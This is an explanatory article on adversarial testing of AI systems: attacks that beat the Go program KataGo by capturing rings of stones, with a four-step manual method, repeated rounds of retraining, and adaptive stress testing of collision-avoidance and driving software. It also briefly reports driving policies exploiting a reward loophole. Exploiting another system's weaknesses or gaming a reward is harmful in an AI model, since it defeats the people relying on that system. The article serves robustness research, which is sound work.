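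Go programs already had other known weaknesses. They often misread ladders, which are long chases across the board where each side has only one sensible move and a distant stone can decide the outcome. They also sometimes miscounted the liberties of very large groups. Wu addressed both by giving KataGo's network extra inputs from hand-written code, but a programmer can do this only for a known weakness. Many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited its misjudgement of rings. The researchers learned of it only after their adversary started winning.

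### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic-adversary against two programs it had not trained against, which they ran at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The best human players would almost never beat either program. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves, and these opponents often played different ones.

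These low win rates could mean that the other programs judge rings better, or that the adversary was too specialized against KataGo to set its trap against other programs. Games played by a human suggest that specialization was largely responsible. Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, shows that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also beat both Leela Zero and KataGo when they had 100,000 visits per move. This KataGo network was newer and had a different design, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

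Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a top professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, and FineArt.

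A person can carry out the method in four steps:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring or come close to one.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make sure that the ring can no longer escape before the program starts to defend it.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The steps don't specify exact moves, so the weakness covers a whole class of positions. An adversary that had just memorised one winning sequence would also have had a high win rate against KataGo, but Pelrine could not have used that sequence against Leela Zero, because Leela Zero would probably have played a different move within a few turns. His games also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the target program if a similar one is available to study.

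### A novice beats the adversary

The cyclic-adversary plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, a novice who co-wrote the study, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points in both games. When the team put the cyclic-adversary on KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

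The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can account for these results. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, the adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo at that setting is already far stronger than the best human, so a player with the adversary's rating should beat a novice every time.

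The adversary beats KataGo but loses to novices, which is the non-transitivity that Wang and colleagues were looking for. Its wins must therefore come from something particular about KataGo, and analysis of the games points to the ring of stones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search modeled its human opponents as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. Pelrine's games provide a different kind of evidence, because he is a strong amateur who could not normally beat these programs, and the only change was that he knew where to attack.

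### Adding meaningless stones

Researchers can also find mistakes by editing positions, without training an opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. They then looked for cases where the extra stones made a program misjudge who was winning or choose a losing move.

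To check that the stones really made no difference, they used a second program, the examiner, which was KataGo at 800 visits. Let s be the original position and s′ the position with the added stones. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, and v the target's. For the target to count as having misjudged who was winning, three conditions had to hold:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

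|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15

|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

So the examiner had to rate the two positions about equally, and the target had to be roughly right about the first and badly wrong about the second.

Checking every possible pair of stones in every position would take far too long, mainly because the examiner is slow. Lan and colleagues avoid most of that work with a simple inequality. If the conditions hold, then

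|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

Computing the left-hand side requires the examiner's estimate only for the original position. If the left-hand side is below 0.4, the search can discard s′ without running the examiner on it, which removes more than 99% of the candidates. The search also works backwards from the end of each game, because a move that matters late in the game usually mattered earlier too and needs no second check. This search was typically more than 100 times faster than an exhaustive one.

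Adding up to two stones could make KataGo without search misjudge who was winning in every game the researchers tried, and choose a losing move in 92% of games. They tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. At 50 visits per move, they could make it misjudge who was winning in 58% of these games and choose a losing move in 68%. In one position, two irrelevant stones led KataGo to rescue four of its own stones instead of capturing a much more valuable group.

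The examiner could have been wrong too, so three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 and agreed on the other 10 after longer thought and discussion. They could confirm every losing move by programs that didn't search, but programs that searched made subtler mistakes, and the players could confirm only 70% of those.

Many of the mistakes occurred because the network relied on the order of recent moves, which it receives along with the position. Lan and colleagues therefore ran KataGo's network a second time with other moves listed as the most recent, and averaged the two sets of move probabilities. With this change and no search, one added stone could produce a losing move in 58% of games, down from 84%. Two added stones could still do so in 89% of games, down from 100%.

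Wang and colleagues object that these positions would not arise in play. The move history given to KataGo implies that KataGo itself played one of the pointless stones, which it would normally not do. An opponent who could force KataGo to make a particular move would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Exploitability depends only on positions an adversary can reach by legal play against the target's actual moves, so Lan's results give no lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

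Edited positions can help a developer find mistakes and collect training examples. Wang's team built one in which Black can win by following a simple rule: if White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. They suggest training an adversary to do this, and add that a later attempt failed to beat KataGo "under realistic judgments". This criticism appears to be the scoring objection to the pass-adversary. That objection does not apply to the cyclic-adversary, which starts from an empty board, makes only legal moves and wins by capturing stones.

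## Retraining Go programs and attacking them again

KataGo's misjudgement of rings is puzzling because self-play already trains a program against an opponent that is trying to beat it. If capturing rings wins games, one side should learn to do it, and the other should then learn to stop it. Go also looks like a favourable game for a defender. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs play far better than people and that an adversary can only make legal moves. Since Go is zero-sum, a program that defends better also plays better, so in principle it can become safer without losing ordinary strength.

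### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Some idealized forms of self-play approach unexploitable play. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games these averages approach perfect play. If a program playing rock-paper-scissors against itself has chosen rock too often, the best response is paper, and playing it makes the record more even. A program that responds only to its latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each version loses every game to the next.

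Go doesn't require this kind of mixing, because both players see the whole board and every position has a best move. A program would eventually play perfectly if it stored a separate value for every position and kept revisiting them all, but Go has far too many positions for that. A real program trains on only the few that its own moves lead to, and it also forgets what it learned earlier. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent games. Under the default settings that Tseng and colleagues give, after generating a billion training positions it would be learning from only the latest 34 million or so.

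Both sides in self-play also use the same network, so they make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the side that owns the ring doesn't defend it, and the side that could capture it doesn't try. The game ends without a capture, so its result doesn't correct the error.

The network has to rely on patterns learned elsewhere when it meets a position it has rarely seen. KataGo's creator gives an example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. In Go, a group is safe if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false, giving no lasting protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that forms a ring, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real, because the stones around them connect through the rest of the ring. Wu says people find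 this odd but usually understand it after a short explanation, while a network seems to need many examples.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind had already tried building testers into training with AlphaStar, its 2019 program that plays StarCraft II. Players in this game command armies in real time and see only part of the map. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that learns to beat the current strategy may forget how to beat an older one.

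DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents earned reward for beating a mixture of opponents, including frozen copies of earlier league members. Main exploiters earned reward only for beating the current main agents, so they could use strategies that would fail against anyone else. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. When an exploiter had won often enough or trained for long enough, a frozen copy of it joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. The main exploiter then restarted from a network that imitated human players, so it could find a different weakness.

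The exploiters gave the main agents training opponents unlike themselves, which ordinary self-play would not have done. In DeepMind's comparisons, a league with exploiters produced stronger main agents than one without, and the final program ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But an exploiter tests only the current version of the main agents, which then keep changing. To measure how exploitable the finished program is, a tester still has to freeze it and train a new adversary against it.

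### Repairing the robots and KataGo

Gleave and colleagues retrained one of their simulated robots, the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, against the adversary that won by lying on the ground, and the adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against this adversary lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker, so they also retrained one against both. They then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them, which won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries also lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the first had won without touching it.

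KataGo's developers began their own repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Go players online found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged, and as the developers added these, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search against the original adversary, up from none before the repair.

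Wang and colleagues then continued training their adversary against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same against the December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a year. Their new ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They also trained an adversary from an early stage of Wang's original run, before it had discovered rings, to encourage it to find a different attack. The resulting adversary exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which this network becomes superhuman, but it worked less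 well against deeper search.

The mistake is strange because the network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, and the sacrifice wouldn't help KataGo even if the recapture were legal. The network's predictions in these positions don't change with the version of the superko rule, so it apparently hasn't learned that the rule matters there. The same shape occurs in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless.

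In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May 2024 network. The new adversary built a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers were trying to build the strongest possible Go program, and ring positions made up a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues gave defence much more weight. Starting from the 2022 network and Wang's original adversary, they did the following nine times:

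1. They retrained the target, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stopped improving.
2. They froze the target and continued training the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games or reached a limit on computation.

The targets quickly learned to beat the adversary they trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though they rarely reached 100%. They also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of games against the final target at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The ring it attacked had only a small group inside. Every adversary attacked a ring, and the rings differed so little that a human would have found all the attacks about equally easy to defend against.

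The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against their targets, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all of these targets even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who saw only the earlier results could have concluded that the repair had worked.

The final target had also become weaker at ordinary Go as it learned to defend against attacks. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. A perfect player would not face this trade-off between defense and ordinary strength.

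As an independent check, the researchers trained a new adversary from the same early stage that had led to the gift attack, without access to the targets from rounds 1 to 8. It found another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, a collection of the adversary's games, describes how it first lures the target into forming pairs of stones with gaps between them. This shape is normally efficient, but here the stones later become part of a large ring. In one game, the first of these shapes appeared on move 24 and the ring had formed by move 102.

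### Changing the network

Most Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its output at a point mainly from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. A transformer layer can compute its output at each point directly from all the others, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but they estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

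The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. A new version trained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional network, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a different weakness, the mishandling of a complicated opening known as the flying dagger, which seems to have reappeared in the transformer. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness with hand-built positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

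Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself contributes to the vulnerability, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits has little incentive to explore. They suggest trying leagues of opponents like AlphaStar's, or the method used to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, which directly targets unexploitable play. They tested neither.

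A 2025 experiment complicates this explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They played each network against the original ring adversary in 720 games, from openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the purely convolutional network and 24% against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. So a network can have trouble with rings without self-play training. It may be enough that rings are rare in the training games, whether people or programs played them. The result is only suggestive, because a weak player can lose a difficult position for many reasons.

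The drop from 70% to 24% is also weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against a new adversary, since Ju and colleagues report no attack trained against it. KataGo's May 2023 network had defended much better than that against the original adversary, but it still lost nearly half its games at 4,096 visits after the adversary trained against it.

### Variants, new attacks and their cost

Retraining a Go program nearly always stopped the attack it had trained against, but a variant of that attack with a different ring then usually succeeded. Only the gift attack was a completely new kind.

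That count partly reflects how the researchers searched, because most of their adversaries started from one that could already attack rings. The two that started from the earlier stage are more informative. One found the gift attack against KataGo, and the other found a ring attack again, even though its target had been through nine rounds of training against them. Rings also come in many forms. Wu lists some of what matters when groups race to capture each other, including the number of liberties, the size of the eyes, and whether three or four groups are involved. An adversary needs only one combination that the program misjudges, and once it has found one, it gets little extra reward for finding others.

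The table shows how much computation the new adversaries needed, in days on one V100 graphics processor. The totals come from Tseng and colleagues and include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last column subtracts that earlier training.

| Target | New attack | Win rate (target's visits) | Total GPU-days, and as a share of the target's training | GPU-days added |
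|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 3,378 (13%) | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) | 4,476 (13%) | 1,098 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,865 (6%) | 1,701 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096) | 3,671 (9%) | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096) | 7,337 (26%) | 5,114 over all nine rounds |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from an early adversary | 81% (512) | 1,401 (5%) | 1,237 |
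| After nine rounds | Ring, from the original adversary | 91% (512) | 2,434 (9%) | 211 |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 (467%) | 409 |

The transformer's 467% looks high only because the transformer itself trained for just 563 GPU-days.

Tseng and colleagues propose the computation needed for an attack as one measure of robustness. Let A(q) be the least computation that could train an adversary to win a share q of its games, using no more computation per move than the target. Every successful attack gives an upper limit on A(q), but no experiment can rule out an attack that needs less computation. Even without an experiment, A(50%) can't exceed the computation needed to train the target, because an equally strong copy would win half the games. The computation used in known attacks is therefore weak evidence of security, which depends on the least an attacker would need.

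The last column of the table makes the maximum look even lower. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days on top of those already spent on an existing adversary, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The first adversary took a lot of computation to train, but later attackers can build on it. They may not need to train anything, since a human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

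Making attacks require more compute still helps a defender who can run more search. Against the target from the ninth round, the adversary with the early start won 81% of games when the target used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, and more training had stopped improving the adversary's results. More search was much less effective against the larger ring. Increasing the visits sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536, only lowered that attack's win rate from 75% to 56%.

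In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as retraining the targets. A defender who can respond after seeing an attack therefore needs far less computation than the attacker, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still learning. The operator of a Go server could do that, but an aircraft manufacturer that validates its software and then leaves it unchanged would have to find the weaknesses before an adversary did.

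### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, edited from an earlier podcast, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many possible combinations to cover and the network will still misjudge some large rings.

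KataGo has changed a lot since Tseng's experiments. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) list an experimental feature from October 2025 that helps people study its blind spots. If a user follows a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is more likely to find that move from the earlier position. In a real game, KataGo can't look ahead along the opponent's line and step back in this way. The May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, and KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei uses these networks, and its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

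These networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so they may not share its weakness. Their strength doesn't rule it out, however, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the first ring attack. Researchers could test this directly by freezing one of these networks and continuing to train the adversary that beat the May 2024 network against it.

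## Searching simulators for likely aircraft and vehicle accidents

The danger to aircraft and cars comes from wind, sensor errors and other people's mistakes, and rarely from an opponent trying to make them crash. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses an adversary to search for the most likely combination of such disturbances that leads to a failure. The adversary loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances. If it could choose them freely, it would nearly always cause a crash, for example by steering an oncoming car into the target's lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash, because no driver could have avoided it and it hardly ever happens.

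*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in September 2015, a few months before DeepMind published AlphaGo, so AST is not an offshoot of AlphaGo. Both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which was already well known from earlier Go programs. The original AST had no neural networks. It also had no self-play, since the target doesn't learn and the adversary never plays against copies of itself.

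### Rewarding likely failures

AST treats a simulation as a series of decisions. At each time step, the following happens:

1. The adversary picks a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot.
2. The simulator works out how the target responds, and moves on to the next situation.
3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was in situation s, written p(x | s), whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance d, which measures how close the run came to one.

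The target doesn't change, so it is part of the environment, as the frozen KataGo was for Wang's adversary. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the adversary log p(x | s) at every step before the last. At the end it adds a bonus R if the run failed, or subtracts d if it didn't. The total for a run is therefore

Σ log p(x | s) + R, if the run ends in failure

Σ log p(x | s) − d, if it doesn't

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so among runs that fail, the highest total belongs to the most likely one.

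Suppose that a run has four steps, each with one independent disturbance from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a disturbance x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Four disturbances of 1 have squares that add up to 4, so their joint density is proportional to exp(−2). One disturbance of 4 and three of 0 have squares that add up to 16, which gives exp(−8). The density of the first sequence is therefore exp(6), or about 400, times that of the second. If both sequences cause a crash, both earn R, but the first scores 6 points more. The disturbances add up to 4 in both sequences, but AST ranks the accident caused by several small disturbances above the one caused by a single large disturbance.

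Lee and colleagues first defined the reward as minus infinity for any run without a failure, so the search did little more than random sampling until it happened to find a failure. They later subtracted the miss distance from the reward, which steers the search towards near misses.

The bonus R has to be large enough that a likely near miss never outscores an unlikely failure. If R = 0, a safe run with a log-probability of −10 and a miss distance of 5 scores −15, while a failure with a log-probability of −20 scores only −20.

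Densities also depend on the units. A step with no disturbance adds about −0.9 to the total when the standard deviation is 1, but about +1.4 when it is 0.1. The same formula can therefore favour shorter failures in one simulator and longer ones in another. It compares two routes fairly only if they have the same number of steps.

### Searching through random seeds

A Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a gust of wind can have any strength. If the search tried a new strength on every visit, it would never return to an earlier one and so could not identify the promising ones. Progressive widening limits the number of different disturbances the search may try at any point to k × N^α, where N is the number of visits to that point. In the aircraft tests, k was 0.5 and α was 0.85, which allows about 25 disturbances after 100 visits and 177 after 1,000. Once the search reaches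 the limit, it chooses among the disturbances it has already tried, much as a Go program chooses among moves. When it leaves the explored part of the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances. It also records the best run so far, which often comes from one of these random endings.

Tree search needs to return to earlier situations and try something else, which many simulators don't allow. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied its collision avoidance system as a compiled program. The testers could restart the program from the beginning, but they could not read or set its internal memory. Lee and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose only seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any situation by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there.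 Choosing seeds at random also produces each disturbance about as often as the simulator normally would.

The target can then remain a black box, but *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* points out that the simulator must still report how probable each disturbance was.

Seeds also make the search less precise. Seed 41 might produce calm air and seed 42 a storm, so the adversary can't make small adjustments to a promising disturbance. Each seed sets every disturbance in a time step, so the adversary can't change the wind without also changing the other pilot's behavior.

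### Near collisions with ACAS X

ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The FAA developed it to replace TCAS, which has been in use since 1993. Its developers computed the best advice from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, rather than having the system learn it from data. They used dynamic programming, an optimization method that works backwards from the possible outcomes.

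Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X in simulated encounters of up to 50 seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data, which they used to generate encounters likely to end in a near collision. Every aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. The pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The adversary controlled the rest of their flying, including during those delays.

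With 2,000 search iterations per encounter, AST found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found them in 25 of 100. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The search picks the worst run it can find from a starting position that was already dangerous, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later prototype had near collisions in about 0.04% of 75 million ordinary simulated encounters. The 82 searches that found no near collision don't show that their encounters were safe, because the search may have missed one.

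In one typical case, the two aircraft passed through each other's altitude during a pilot's five-second delay. By the time the pilot began to climb as instructed, that pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but after the next delay the response again came too late. In other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass.

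The most useful result came from encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. AST found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them gained any vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it, which makes the result a good check on the method. AST found a real design problem without using any information about how ACAS X works.

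### Failures in one system but not in the other

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know whether ACAS X ever fails where TCAS would have succeeded. Random testing is especially poor at finding such cases, because both systems rarely fail and ACAS X is safer overall. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore run two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feed both the same seeds. The disturbances are identical until the two systems give different advice, after which each simulator draws disturbances that fit its own situation.

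With 1 for the system under test and 2 for the one it is compared with, the total for a run in which only the first system fails is

Σ (log p₁ + log p₂) + R + d₂

The adversary gains R if the first system fails and loses d₁ if it doesn't. It loses R if the second system fails and gains d₂ if it doesn't. The adversary therefore gets the best total from a likely sequence that makes the first system fail and leaves the aircraft far apart under the second.

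*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports 2,700 searches in each direction, with the ten best runs saved from each search. Of the 27,000 runs aimed at ACAS X, 28 ended in a near collision that TCAS avoided, and these came from 10 starting positions. Of the runs aimed at TCAS, 39 ended in a near collision that ACAS X avoided, and these came from 22 starting positions. Runs from the same search may be close variants of each other, so it is probably fairer to compare the number of starting positions. That comparison agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

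ACAS X, the newer system, warns pilots later than TCAS does, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they passed through each other's altitude before they could. It then strengthened its earlier advice, which brought them back together. TCAS gave no advice in the same encounter, and the aircraft missed each other.

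In a failure characteristic of TCAS, two aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude and received instructions just as they were crossing. Following the instructions brought them closer. TCAS then reversed its advice, and the pilots' delays made the aircraft cross twice more before they nearly collided. ACAS X prevented this by giving its advice slightly earlier and not changing it.

### A flight planner, a crossing and ships

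The flight-management study shows that a count of failures can be misleading. It tested a program that turns a flight plan into a detailed path. The adversary chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each. A turn counted as a failure if its length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs each, AST found failures in 4,394 and random sampling in 5. But many of AST's failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row, and some runs barely differed. Random sampling found its first failure at run 128, not much later than AST at run 61. AST's main contribution was finding a subtler fault, in which two waypoints about 500 feet apart produced a turn roughly three nautical miles too long.

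*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed hand-written rules and ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In two of three scenarios, the collision was the pedestrian's fault, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the third, the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual, and the collision happened because the car ignored pedestrians who were not yet in the road.

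The researchers also tried a neural network in place of tree search, and the collisions it found were more likely in every scenario. They report that it needed far fewer simulator steps, for example 800,000 instead of 491 million in the first scenario. But they multiplied the average number of steps for one tree search by 100, because a dependable answer needs repeated searches. Without that factor, the network needed about 6 and 16 times fewer steps in two scenarios, but tree search needed over 40 times fewer in the easiest one.

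Some later work does borrow from AlphaZero. In *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lytskjold and Mengshoel added two neural networks to the tree search, one to estimate the value of a disturbance and one to choose disturbances when finishing a run. On a simple simulator with two boats, 39% of searches found a collision, compared with 35.5% for ordinary AST. With 200 searches each, this difference could easily be due to chance. Saving the simulator's state so that searches didn't have to start from the beginning helped more clearly, cutting the average time per run by 45%.

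They also tested the software of an autonomous ferry, milliAmpere 2, in a detailed simulator. The adversary varied the delay in the ferry's information about another vessel during a sharp turn. The ferry misjudged where the vessel was, sped up, and could no longer stop when the danger became clear.

The latest version of AST addresses one of the method's main drawbacks, that tree search starts again for every encounter. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network to steer several ships towards a target ship. The network has a memory of earlier observations because it receives only part of the information in the simulator. It worked in different kinds of encounters, and the researchers could also adapt it to work against another version of the target's collision avoidance system.

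### Neural-network drivers

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two targets that, unlike all those so far, had learned their behaviour from data. Both were neural networks trained to stay two seconds behind another car on a motorway, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The adversary drove the car in front and received more reward the closer the follower came. Its reward had no likelihood term. Instead, the researchers limited its speed and acceleration to plausible values and did not let it interfere with the follower's sensors, so that any collision would be the follower's fault.

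In earlier tests with hand-designed manoeuvres, neither driver had crashed in ten hours, and the imitation-trained one looked safer because its smallest gap was 1.7 seconds, against 1.1 for the other. But over 50,000 episodes against each driver, the adversary caused 11,227 crashes with the imitation-trained driver and 16 with the other. The imitation-trained driver kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait until the follower was speeding up to close it, and then brake as hard as it could.

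The amount of driving may explain part of the contrast with the earlier tests. At the speeds the drivers had trained on, the adversary needed an average of 563 five-minute episodes, or about 47 hours, to cause its first crash. The second driver's 16 crashes are also a lower bound, because in one of the two speed ranges where it crashed, its first crash came after an average of 2,451 episodes, and training stopped at 2,500.

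Each training run converged on one way of causing crashes, a tendency known as mode collapse, but the way differed between runs. Testers can therefore find more weaknesses by training several adversaries from scratch than by training one for longer.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also suggests that imitation leaves gaps in what a driving model learns. It placed two versions of the same model near the edge of a road. The version trained by self-play slowed down and steered back, while the version trained by imitation drifted off the road. Human drivers rarely get into that position, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get out of it.

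Self-play can leave blind spots in driving policies, as it does in Go. *CounterPlay* (2026) examined a policy that still had trouble giving way after 100 billion steps of self-play, in which it had met only copies of itself. Another billion steps of ordinary training helped less than returning to a moment before each failure and searching for a driving style that would have avoided it. Some faults come from the reward instead of the opponents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) traced some of their policies' failures to a loophole in the reward for traffic lights and to the lack of any incentive to stop at stop signs. More self-play would not fix these failures, because the policy already does what the reward encourages.

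Adversaries can also supply training data. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated dangerous scenes against two learned driving systems and retrained the systems on them. On a benchmark, one system's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and the other's from 37.5% to 19.2%. These figures don't show how the retrained systems would cope with a new adversary, a test that KataGo's repairs failed. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that adversaries often create situations that no driver could resolve, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot, and that training on these makes a system worse at normal driving.

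Engineers may still choose by hand which problems to test a learned flight controller against. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) tested a learned throttle controller with a fixed combination of problems, including noisy readings, delayed actions and a switch to a different aerodynamic model. The test shows how the controller handles that combination but doesn't search for a worse one.

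### When the simulator is wrong

AST's results depend on probabilities that come from expert judgement or recorded data, as Stanford AI Lab explains in an overview of these methods. Either source can be wrong.

In the four-step example, AST favored four small disturbances over one large one by 400 to 1. That ratio depends entirely on the normal distribution, under which large values are extremely rare. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and thicker tails, and the logarithm of its density falls in proportion to |x| instead of x². The absolute values add up to 4 in both sequences, so under a Laplace distribution the two are equally likely and AST would favor neither. With a standard deviation of 1, a disturbance beyond 4 in either direction occurs about once in 16,000 draws from the normal distribution and once in 290 from the Laplace, so engineers with only a few hundred measurements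 could easily choose the wrong distribution.

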